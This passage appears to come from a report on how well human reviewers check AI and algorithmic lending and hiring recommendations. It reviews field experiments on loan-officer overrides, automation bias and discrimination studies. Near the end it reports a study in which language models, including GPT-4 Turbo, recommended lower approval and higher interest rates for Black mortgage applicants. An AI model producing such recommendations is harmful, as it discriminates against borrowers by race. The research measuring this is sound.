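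Lenders commonly respond by testing a model on approved loans only, the "known good-bad" approach. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that this can be highly misleading, because the lender will use the model on everyone who applies. Statistical corrections estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar records. They generally assume that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded data would have behaved alike, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The first assumption fails when loan officers act on soft information that the records leave out, and the second fails when the lender always refuses certain kinds of applicant. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often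 fail even when the records include everything relevant. A more cautious approach is to report a range, such as the 3 to 88 per cent above, and to narrow it only with assumptions the lender is willing to defend.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

A lender can avoid much of this problem by showing the tool's recommendation in some cases, hiding it in others, and letting chance decide which. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this reveals the difference in errors between the two arrangements, even though the total number of errors in each remains unknown. An invented lending example shows why. A lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups and later observes the following:

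| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 680 |
| Approved and defaulted | 40 | 50 |
| Approved and repaid | 660 | 630 |

Because the groups were random, each should contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. Officers who saw the recommendation approved 30 more of these people, so they must have wrongly refused 30 fewer. They also made ten fewer bad approvals. The tool therefore prevented about 40 errors per 1,000 applicants, although the total number of wrongful refusals in each group is unknown.

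In the Wisconsin trial, case numbers determined whether the court saw the tool's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. Seeing it did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but the tool produced a recommendation for every case, so the researchers could calculate limits on how well it would have done. On missed court dates and new violent crime, it would have made significantly more errors than the court did.

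The method assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. This assumption may fail in lending if officers also use the score to set the interest rate, since a higher rate makes the loan harder to repay. A related approach compares lenient and strict officers. If applications are assigned to them at random, the lenient officers' approvals show what happens to some of the applicants whom strict officers would refuse. The approach requires nearly random assignment and provides no information about applicants whom every officer would refuse.

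A further weakness of randomising case by case is that a reviewer who sees the tool on half her files carries what she learns over to the other half. She may grow complacent, tire of false warnings, or get better at spotting the tool's mistakes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. They show that each of the three changes biases the results of case-by-case randomisation.

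Wang and Baiocchi split the long-run effect of a tool into an immediate effect, on people using it for the first time, and a habituation effect, which develops with use. If a tool raises accuracy by four points at first, but growing complacency then lowers it by six, the long-run effect is minus two points. A short pilot would measure only the four-point gain. Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", which compares the performance of people who have used the tool and then lost it with that of people who never had it.

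Assigning each reviewer to work with or without the tool on all cases measures the long-run effect but can't separate its parts. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose that some reviewers always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. The design assumes that reviewers don't influence one another, which is doubtful in an open-plan office, and that the vendor doesn't update the tool during the trial. It also needs many reviewers, so a bank with a dozen credit analysts may learn very little from it.

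### Planted errors and second reviews

A firm can also test reviewers on cases whose answers it already knows. A tool that is 99 per cent accurate makes only about ten errors in a sample of 1,000 files, too few to estimate what share a reviewer catches, so the firm can plant more. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, describe doing this by altering correct outputs or reusing old mistakes that someone has since corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in bulk but may not resemble the tool's natural errors. Old mistakes are realistic, but the firm has only the ones somebody noticed, so the test may omit the errors reviewers find hardest to see.

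A firm has to plant many errors to estimate *c* precisely. If a reviewer catches five out of 20, the best estimate of *c* is 25 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 49 per cent, which is too wide to establish whether she clears an 18 per cent threshold. If she catches 50 out of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 19 to 31 per cent. Planted errors measure only *c*, so the firm also needs test cases with sound recommendations to estimate *a*.

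Testing may itself make people more careful. If a firm plants errors in 5 per cent of files, a reviewer whose tool is 99 per cent accurate sees wrong recommendations in about 6 per cent of her files instead of 1 per cent. Yin and colleagues propose a scheme to keep people checking, in which workers know what share of tasks contains a planted error and earn a bonus for each error they correct. The extra care is a drawback for measurement, because the reviewer may be less alert when the tests stop.

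The remaining option is to have a second person review a random sample of decisions, ideally without seeing what the tool or the first reviewer concluded. The sample needs to be random because a firm that re-examines only complaints, defaults or escalated alerts will miss errors that led to none of these. In compliance, this may be the only practical way to look for wrongly closed alerts. In credit, a second analyst can judge whether a refusal followed policy and was reasonable given the information on file, but not whether the applicant would have repaid.

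Re-review treats the second opinion as correct, or at least assumes that its error rate is known. If 100 of 1,000 accepted recommendations are wrong, a second reviewer who spots 80 per cent of the wrong ones and objects to 5 per cent of the sound ones will raise 125 objections, 45 of them mistaken. A firm that knows both rates can work back to the true figure of 100. If it doesn't know them, a single fallible check per case generally can't establish the accuracy of the original output, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). The firm then needs several independent checks, or an expert panel to resolve disagreements, which cost considerably more.

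### From the laboratory to the job

Experimenters avoid most of these difficulties by choosing tasks with known answers, but this makes the error rates they measure hard to apply to real work, partly because bad advice is so common in experiments. A quarter of the recommendations in Mishra and colleagues' experiment were wrong, and the simulated assistants in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) were wrong 29 or 36 per cent of the time. These high rates give experimenters enough errors to study. The car-price participants made 3,840 decisions in all, and a tool that was right 99 per cent of the time would have given them only about 38 wrong recommendations. But people who often get bad advice have good reason to distrust the next recommendation. They will probably reject more sound advice and catch more errors than staff using a reliable tool, so laboratory figures may overstate aversion to these tools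 and understate deference to them.

Participants also differ from professional reviewers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and about seven used a simulated AI. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and appraisers. An experienced loan officer may recognise errors that a novice can't, but she may also trust her own judgment too much.

The car-price participants also had little at stake. They earned a fixed £2.50 for about 17 minutes' work, and nothing happened to them if they were wrong. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them. But higher stakes need not make a loan officer more independent if she most fears having to defend an override. She also works under targets and queues for months, which few experiments reproduce.

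Comparisons between two versions of a screen may carry over to real work better than the error rates themselves, because both versions are tested under the same unrealistic conditions. But the results of these comparisons can still depend on the task. Across the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), written explanations helped people both accept good advice and recover from bad advice on law-school admission questions, but on a set of visual puzzles they raised confidence without improving accuracy.

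## What loan officers add and lose when they can override a model

The main argument for letting loan officers override a model is that they often have information about a case that the model lacks, which participants in laboratory experiments rarely do. But officers also have sales targets, personal ties and long working days. Field studies of real loans find signs that both the extra information and these pressures affect decisions, but whether officers do better than the model overall is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

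### A slider for trade credit

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. This trade credit normally carries no interest, so the seller's main decision is how much to give each customer. The firms, which had more than 7,000 customers each on average, subscribed to Credit2B, a service that pools their payment records with other data. Its model predicts whether a customer will pay late, and the service turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line.

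At the end of November 2018, about half of the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider that let them adjust the recommended credit line up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other lenders saw the recommendation as before and could still lend more or less than recommended. Across the sample, the credit outstanding differed from the recommended line by 62 per cent on average. But most lenders used Credit2B's report to document each loan, and some needed a manager's approval to depart from it. The slider made overrides easier by changing the figure in the report itself, so the experiment compares easier overrides with harder ones. It has no group in which the model decided alone.

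Deviations from the model grew 18 per cent more in the slider group than in the control group. Total lending did not change detectably. Lenders made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and they moved credit towards customers with lower scores. By the model's scores, this made their portfolios riskier. Yet over the next two months late payment fell 13 per cent more in the slider group, and scores from Experian, a credit bureau that did not use Credit2B's lending data, rose two to three points more.

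The improvement came entirely from very opaque borrowers, meaning private companies with no public accounts and no presence on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. For listed companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, the two groups did equally well. Costello and colleagues conclude that models can now get from online traces some of the information lenders used to learn in person. That may be right, but lenders with the slider did not detectably increase their deviations from the model's figure for private borrowers with social media accounts. If they left the figure alone, we would expect equal results, so the experiment can't show how good their overrides would have been for these borrowers.

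Results were worse for borrowers with many lenders to choose from. Their payment performance deteriorated relative to the control group, and their Experian scores fell by 1.2 points more. A seller competing for a customer has a reason to offer more credit than the risk justifies, and sellers may have deliberately accepted more risk to win sales, because orders grew 68 per cent more in the slider group. But the order figures come partly from borrowers' projections and could not be broken down by customer, and it is unclear how orders could rise so much while total credit stayed the same. Still, a model trained only to predict late payment does not account for the value of a sale, so some overrides that look bad on credit risk may be good for the business.

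Random assignment makes the overall improvement fairly credible, at least over two months. The results for particular kinds of borrower are less certain because the researchers did not preregister the groups they compared, though they took them from existing theory. Credit2B also did not record the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

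### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. From 2016 to 2020, its loan officers assessed small-business owners using financial records and soft information, such as a firm's reputation. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application by itself. The company then hired experienced officers from other institutions and gave them the final decision. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, so the model could no longer offset high risk with a high rate. Competition was also pushing the company towards a broader set of borrowers, for whom it expected soft information to matter more.

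In this third arrangement, a customer officer in the field helps the applicant apply. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal. It also recommends an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it advises refusal. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer makes the decision and must write down the reasons.

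Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the AI, granting an average credit line of CNY 161,846 at 14.5 per cent interest for about 25 months. The AI's averages were CNY 126,947, 18.2 per cent and about 17 months. The AI had advised refusal for 61 per cent of the loans the officers approved. Because the sample leaves out every application they turned down, it can't show how often they overturned the AI's refusals.

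Officers rarely rejected applications that the AI approved, so nearly all their overrides of its yes-or-no advice turned refusals into approvals. This could be due to automation bias towards approvals, well-founded trust in them, or a job in which success meant approving loans. The data can't separate these explanations. A single override rate could hide a large difference in how these officers treated the AI's approvals and refusals.

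Average profit per loan was CNY 13,153 under the officers' decisions and an estimated CNY 12,109 under the AI's terms, a difference of about 9 per cent. The officers' effect varied widely between loans. According to Chen and colleagues, officers raised the estimated profit on 57 per cent of loans, so they generally lowered it on the other 43 per cent or so. Their contribution averaged only 0.2 per cent of the amount borrowed, with a standard deviation of 6.2.

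### What went with better and worse decisions

Chen and colleagues then looked for loan features associated with a larger or smaller contribution from the officer. They used a language model to sort the officers' written comments by topic, after three assistants had classified 2,000 of them by hand. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points of the amount borrowed, so one point on a CNY 100,000 loan is CNY 1,000. All the full-year effects and the half-year effects marked with an asterisk are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

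| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment by the officer | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48* |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47* |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79* |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40* | +0.48* |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27* | +0.15 |
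| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57* | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88* | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60* | −0.94* |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32* | −1.72* |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35* | −0.74* |
| Approved in a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60* |
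| Approved next to a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85* |

The first five rows measure soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. Another recorded that a borrower's son was willing to help with repayment. Facts like these can change the meaning of figures the AI already has, as the severance pay did for the German couple.

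Hometown ties were associated with a loss of a full point. An officer from the borrower's province might learn more about the borrower, but the loss suggests that favouritism outweighed any such knowledge. Loan officers are also supposed to visit the customer officers who prepare applications and check that they aren't misrepresenting borrowers. Chen and colleagues expect fewer of these visits in remote areas, where the journey is long.

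The company showed each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, which made targets hard to ignore. Chen and colleagues counted an officer as under pressure if she had approved fewer loans so far that day than the median officer had by the same time in the previous week. Loans approved under this pressure did 0.7 points worse against the AI's terms.

The evidence on algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues quote the view that "we have better judgement than the model", but they did not measure the officers' attitudes. They inferred aversion partly from cases where the borrower had loans elsewhere, reasoning that the AI is better at complex cases and officers should therefore adjust its terms less. But these borrowers may be riskier, and generous terms lose more money on risky borrowers whatever the officer thinks of algorithms. The other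 sign was a request for documents that the AI had already processed. This could be ordinary checking, and it was less common when the officer had a referral or other soft information. The effect of these requests was no longer statistically significant once the researchers considered all the features together.

Fatigue is also an inference, and haste would explain the result equally well. The peak hours were 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon. Officers started at 8, so they were unlikely to be exhausted by the morning peak. The holiday effect covers only 5 per cent of loans.

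### The change in July 2024

Until July 2024, the company did not explicitly count loan quality when it evaluated officers. From then on, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. The last two columns of the table compare the periods before and after this change.

After the change, comments on family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, although the evidence for business prospects is borderline. The losses from hometown ties and remote areas shrank by more than three quarters. This is consistent with officers starting to worry about defaults and asking harder questions of borrowers from their own province. But the number of approvals still made up half of an officer's evaluation, and the loss among officers who were behind their colleagues grew.

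The losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to aversion and fatigue also increased. They suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended on loan quality, and that making decisions became more tiring. An officer who will be blamed for a default may put more trust in her own judgment, even when the model's prediction is better.

The new policy may not explain all of this. It applied to every officer from the same day, so there was no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated the lending department from the department that brought in applications. One executive had previously run both. The researchers also excluded loans that had not matured when they collected the data, which probably affected loans from late 2024 more than earlier ones.

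### How firm is the profit figure?

The profit under the officers' decisions is calculated from real payments, but nobody knows what the company would have earned by following the AI, so estimates of what officers add depend on assumptions about borrowers. In one example from the paper, the AI recommended a credit line of CNY 100,000 at 15.8 per cent. The officer granted CNY 200,000 at 13.8 per cent, and the borrower drew CNY 100,000, on which the company made CNY 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the credit line the borrower would have drawn half as much. Under that assumption, the AI's terms would have earned CNY 3,491, and the officer added CNY 2,442.

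But the AI's credit line was large enough to cover the CNY 100,000 the borrower drew. If the borrower had drawn the same amount at the AI's higher rate, the profit would have been about CNY 6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost the company CNY 1,049. Chen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume the same borrowing, because people tend to borrow more when their limit is higher. But they reran their analysis of the loan features under that assumption, and most of the effects became much smaller.

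The finding that officers raised average profit depends just as much on the interest rate assumed for the 61 per cent of loans that the AI would have refused. Chen and colleagues use the average rate on loans approved in the previous month, as if the company had lent the money to someone else. Another draft of the analysis used the AI's own recommended rate, which was generally higher. With that rate, the AI's average profit on the same 18,490 loans was CNY 13,377, more than the officers' CNY 13,153, and the officers' average contribution fell from 0.2 per cent of the amount borrowed to minus 0.5 per cent. Neither rate is clearly right, since the AI's advice was to lend these applicants nothing.

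The treatment of default may be a bigger weakness. About 16 per cent of the loans in the sample defaulted, which at this company means a payment was at least ten days late. Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms, although officers lent 27 per cent more on average and for eight months longer. Liu (2026), in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the most troubling assumption. If a borrower defaulted on the officer's large loan but would have repaid the AI's smaller one, the calculation still counts the smaller loan as a default. It therefore attributes to the officer only the loss on the extra money lent, even though her decision caused the whole loss.

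When the AI would have refused a loan, the assumption can make the AI look worse or better than it should. Suppose the AI would have refused a borrower, its suggested amount was CNY 50,000, and an officer lends CNY 100,000 anyway. If the borrower repays nothing, the calculation counts a loss on CNY 50,000 against the AI, although the company would have lost nothing by following its advice. If the borrower repays in full, the calculation counts interest in the AI's favour on a loan it would not have made. Whether these errors favour the officers overall depends on how much such borrowers repaid.

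Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the loans that did not default, and most of the effects held. This deals with the problem by excluding the loans on which a bad override did the most damage. Liu suggests estimating how the risk of late payment changes with a loan's amount, interest rate and length, then applying that estimate to the AI's terms. The company could also check which overrides were followed by late payment, taking the AI's risk score into account.

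The data exclude applications that officers refused. This doesn't affect the average where the AI would also have refused, because both decisions lead to no loan. But it could matter a great deal for the effects of soft information. Most of the recorded comments are favourable, such as a supportive son, good prospects or a lawsuit about to end, while cases where an officer discovered something discouraging and refused the loan are missing. Liu expects this to exaggerate the benefit of soft information, and thinks the losses from personal ties and targets may, if anything, be understated. He would worry little if officers refused fewer than 5 per cent of the applications that the AI approved, and much more at 20 or 30 per cent. Such refusals were rare, so the missing applications probably don't invalidate the findings.

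The losses from remote areas, from officers who were behind their colleagues and from borrowers with other loans appeared under every alternative calculation. The hometown effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues used the AI's estimated profit to predict the actual profit, instead of subtracting one from the other. Among the measures of soft information, explanations of lawsuits and unusual cash flows held up best. But all twelve features together explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in the officers' contribution, so most of the difference between better and worse overrides remains unexplained. Because there were only 24 officers, the usual tests may also make the results look more certain than they are.

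Even if the gain of CNY 1,044 per loan is real, it doesn't account for the officers' pay, including pay for half-hour meetings with applicants who were then refused. The profit formula counts only the borrower's payments and the money lent. The researchers also didn't compare 2024 with the AI-only years, so they can't say whether bringing the officers back was profitable.

### Bankers with nothing extra to go on

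*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested bankers who, unlike the officers at the Chinese lender, could not question the applicant. The study was done with a large German savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The bankers advised customers on which loans to fund, a task close to underwriting, although the money at risk belonged to the customer.

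Twenty-seven bankers each judged ten loans, drawn from a set of 24 that had already been repaid or defaulted. They had the same seven facts as the AI, including the borrower's income and the loan's purpose. For each loan, they rated the risk and recommended whether to invest, then did both again after seeing the AI's risk rating. A correct recommendation could earn them ten euros.

The bankers moved towards the AI's recommendations, but their final recommendations matched the AI's in only 70 per cent of the 270 cases. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. With so few bankers, however, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two. If the accuracy figures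 compare the AI and the bankers on the same cases, they imply that slightly fewer than half of the bankers' departures from the AI were right. That is roughly what one would expect from people who had no additional information and were not especially biased.

The bank's customers still followed advice more when a banker was involved, especially on the riskier loans. In the second stage, customers decided whether to invest money provided for the study in ten of the loans, received advice, and could then change their decisions. Some were told that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. Both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans. A third group received the banker's advice with no mention of the AI, and followed it about as much as those who knew the banker had used one.

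Customers did not prefer the banker and AI together to the banker alone, which suggests they did not believe that the two improved each other's work. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the explanation was emotional trust, as people felt more comfortable with advice that involved a person. Customers benefited from this trust because most of the advice was good, but it would also have made bad advice more persuasive. The comparison with the third group is complicated because customers were told how accurate the AI was but not how accurate the banker alone was.

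A bank can therefore benefit from having a person approve AI advice even when that person doesn't make the advice more accurate. This gives the bank a much stronger commercial reason to keep a reviewer than to check whether the reviewer catches errors.

### Telling information from incentive

Officers are most likely to improve on a model when they have learned a specific fact that bears on repayment and was unavailable to the model. The finished home renovation is a good example, because it explains a rise in debt that would otherwise count against the borrower, and someone else could verify it. A remark that the borrower seems capable may be true, but it is weaker support for an override because an officer who is three approvals behind her colleagues could write the same thing. The Chinese lender required a written rationale for every decision, including those made under pressure, so a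 bank can learn little about what prompted an override from the fact that the officer gave a reason.

Patterns across many decisions are more revealing. This lender assigns applications at random, so officers who are behind on their targets should receive much the same applicants as those who are ahead. If the officers who are behind overturn more refusals, the target is probably the reason. The lender can also compare busy and quiet hours, provided similar people apply at both times. It doesn't have to wait for defaults to make these comparisons, and it can include refused applications, which avoids the selective labels problem.

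This comparison can't show which individual overrides were wrong or detect a pressure that affects every officer equally, such as a department-wide bonus. It also can't show what the lender wants from its officers. The trade-credit sellers who took on riskier customers may have been responding to their incentives as their employers intended. An officer who lends more to win a customer has made a commercial decision, and a bank that allows such decisions should record them as commercial, so that nobody later assumes they were based on knowledge about the borrower.

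## Whether human review stops discriminatory lending recommendations

Human review of AI lending recommendations is meant to prevent discrimination as well as improve accuracy. If a model treats women or members of a minority worse than other applicants, the reviewer is supposed to notice and correct it. European law partly relies on this, since the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Review can only work this way if the reviewer can recognise an unfair recommendation from the applicant's file and is willing to overrule it, and the evidence gives reason to doubt both.

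### A test with bankers and recruiters

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human review stops discriminatory AI recommendations. The study, done for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

The researchers wanted these professionals to decide about real people, so they first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. A loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, would grow to 300 points, and each applicant decided how much, if anything, to return. On average, applicants chose to return 108 points. They also added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as the measure of how well they would do a job.

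The researchers then trained models to predict these results. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. Some worked without AI, some with the fair AI and some with the discriminatory one. The AI graded each applicant on a five-step scale from double minus to double plus, with a separate grade for each characteristic it used. Bankers earned what one of their chosen applicants repaid.

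In some ways, the experiment gave the professionals a better chance of catching discrimination than a loan officer has. The researchers warned those using the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed each applicant's gender and nationality next to the AI's grade, and most pairs of applicants differed in either gender or nationality. A loan officer usually sees one application at a time, and nobody tells her that the tool is biased.

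### How much the advice mattered

Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had predicted they would prefer the fair one.

An early project page, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", while the full report says that the advice influenced them. Both descriptions are defensible because the effect was small. Someone who never looked at the grades would still pick the higher-graded of two applicants about half the time. Compared with that baseline, the AI changed roughly five choices in 100 where its advice was strongest. Some of that difference could be coincidence, since a high income, for example, helped an applicant with both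 the professionals and the AI. But the grades still had an effect after the researchers took the applicants' characteristics into account.

The professionals would have done better to follow the advice more often, as these averages show:

| | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |
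| Chosen with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the discriminatory AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Neither AI improved the professionals' choices, and those who worked alone did no better than chance. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the figures, but the models were trained on these same 528 applicants, and the researchers did not test them on a separate group. The AI's lead would probably be smaller with new applicants.

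The table also shows that, in lending, applicants recommended by the fair AI repaid about five points less than those recommended by the discriminatory AI, which used gender and nationality. In this game, a bank that cared only about repayment would have preferred the discriminatory AI.

### What happened to the bias

The professionals often rejected the advice, but that didn't protect applicants from the discriminatory AI. We can judge the AI's effect against the choices the professionals made without it. In those choices, being a woman raised an applicant's chance of selection by about four percentage points across both professions, and there was a less certain preference for Germans. The bankers alone showed no bias by gender or nationality. They gave more weight to income, which the human resources staff largely disregarded.

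The report gives the AI's effect on bias only for bankers and human resources staff combined, so it doesn't show whether the AI affected the bankers, who started without a bias, as much as it affected the human resources staff.

With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The discriminatory AI also moved choices towards men, but the researchers' accounts differ on how far. The report's summary and the conference paper say it created a bias against women. A more detailed section of the report says it reduced the bias against men, though that section also describes a reversal among male professionals.

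The discriminatory AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI gave no grade for nationality, but the German professionals were as biased against Italians with it as without it. They could still see nationality on the screen and act on it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a concern raised by the economist Khan, that even a fair AI could make prejudice more effective. Suppose a banker is willing to accept slightly lower repayment in order to lend to someone of her own nationality. If she has to guess who will repay, she will sometimes overestimate the other applicant and lend to him instead. An accurate grade from the AI removes these errors. They found no sign of this effect in the experiment. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI and no AI.

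This suggests that the two sources of bias added up. The AI moved choices in one direction, each reviewer's preferences moved them in the direction she favoured, and neither corrected the other. The researchers say that professionals followed the discriminatory AI more when it shared their preferences. But this doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it more, because they would have chosen many of the same applicants without it.

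Professionals who used the discriminatory AI rated it as no less fair than the others rated the fair one, despite the warning. Bankers reported relying on the AI less than human resources staff reported, but people's reported reliance was not significantly related to how often they followed the advice. A lender therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they resist a biased tool.

### What the professionals said afterwards

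The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and let them try the biased and unbiased systems again while thinking aloud. Many put their employer's instructions first, even where those instructions might be biased. One German participant asked whether he was meant to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination by AI systems.

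These attitudes may explain why a warning had so little effect, though a sample of thirteen volunteers can't show how common they are. A reviewer may see that a recommendation disadvantages a group but still regard it as company policy that she has no authority to change. In later workshops, participants asked to see whether earlier AI-supported decisions had turned out well and wanted clearer guidance on when to override recommendations.

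The interviewees thought they judged individual circumstances better than the AI did, and they wanted facts that the experiment had left out, such as whether an applicant was married or lived in social housing. One said that living in social housing would lower an applicant's score because it probably meant a lower income. Such facts could be useful soft information, but they could also introduce the unequal treatment that the reviewer is supposed to prevent.

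### An older lending experiment and the 90 per cent figure

The difficulty appeared in experiments before language models came into use. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), online workers used a risk score to make predictions about borrowers and criminal defendants. They could not reliably judge the score's accuracy or their own, did not adjust their reliance to the score's performance, and responded to it in biased ways. Because these were lay people using the simple risk scores of the time, the study is better evidence about human judgment than about current tools or professional lenders.

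A study of hiring found a much higher rate of deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had people screen résumés, some with a simulated AI that preferred candidates of a particular race. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of every race at equal rates. Those with a biased AI favoured the same group as the AI did in up to 90 per cent of cases, a result that has been widely reported.

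That hiring figure should not be applied to credit, because it is the top of a range and the researchers had matched the résumés for quality. When candidates are equally good, a reviewer has no evidence against the recommendation and loses nothing by accepting it, so even a weak hint can decide the choice. Loan applicants differ in income, debts and payment history, which give a reviewer reasons to disagree with the recommendation. A lender also usually measures each applicant against a standard, whereas an employer chooses between people for limited places. The hiring result is more relevant to borderline loan applications, where the file could support either decision.

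### One mortgage application, two races

Neither the simulated AI in the hiring study nor the models in the Commission's experiment came from actual lending. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) examines language models' recommendations on real mortgage applications. No human reviewer took part, so the study shows which recommendations a reviewer might receive but not how the reviewer would respond to them.

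The researchers took 1,000 loan applications that American lenders had reported to the government for 2022. They made six versions of each, changing only the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). Details such as income, loan amount and property value stayed the same. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and which interest rate to offer, from 3 to 10 per cent in half-point steps. Any average difference between the Black and white versions must come from the stated race.

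| Disadvantage for Black applicants | Approval (percentage points) | Interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit score | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Low credit score (about 654) | 13.3 | 0.47 |
| Average, after an instruction to "use no bias" | none | 0.14 |

For a borrower with a low score and an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years. Bowen and colleagues also express the gaps as credit score points. They say in one place that a Black applicant would need a score 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval, but elsewhere they put the effect of race at about 120 points. The 120-point figure follows from their main regression, in which 61 extra points raise the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, about half the effect of race.

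The researchers also found disparities when they left out race and instead gave the applicant a name that people associate with one race, or a city with a larger or smaller Black population. Most lenders would not tell a model an applicant's race, but a model given the whole file would often have the name and the city. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, of different sizes and generations, showed similar patterns. The researchers do not expect most lenders to underwrite mortgages with an off-the-shelf model.

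The main experiment dates from April 2024, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. Newer models in the study were not reliably better than older ones, which is a reason to test current models but doesn't show how they behave.

Bowen and colleagues added the instruction to "use no bias" to the questions about loan approval and interest rates. This removed the gap in approvals but only about 60 per cent of the gap in interest rates. A lender that checked only approvals would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

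### Why the recommendations look sound

Apart from race, the model's recommendations were fairly sensible. Bowen and colleagues compared its suggested interest rates with those of real lenders, using approved loans for which they could get the borrowers' true credit scores from Freddie Mac, a large buyer of American mortgages. When the model did not see the borrower's race, its rates correlated strongly with the lenders' rates. They also helped predict which borrowers would fall behind on payments, even after the researchers accounted for the lenders' pricing.

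A bank that tested the tool in this way, or a reviewer who found that it usually agreed with her, would have good reason to trust it but little evidence that it was fair. A tool can match experienced lenders on most of what matters to repayment and still treat one group worse. In the same data, Black and white borrowers were about equally likely to fall behind. Once the researchers adjusted for credit risk, neither the real lenders nor the race-blind model charged Black borrowers more. But when they told the model the borrower's actual race, it suggested substantially higher rates for Black borrowers.

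The disadvantage is also hard to see because it is small in any one case. The model could only move interest rates in half-point steps, so an average gap of 0.35 points would arise if seven in ten Black applicants got a rate one step higher than a white applicant would, and the other three got the same rate. A reviewer sees 5.5 per cent on a file where 5 per cent would also have been reasonable, and she cannot tell from the file that the model would have suggested 5 per cent for a white applicant.

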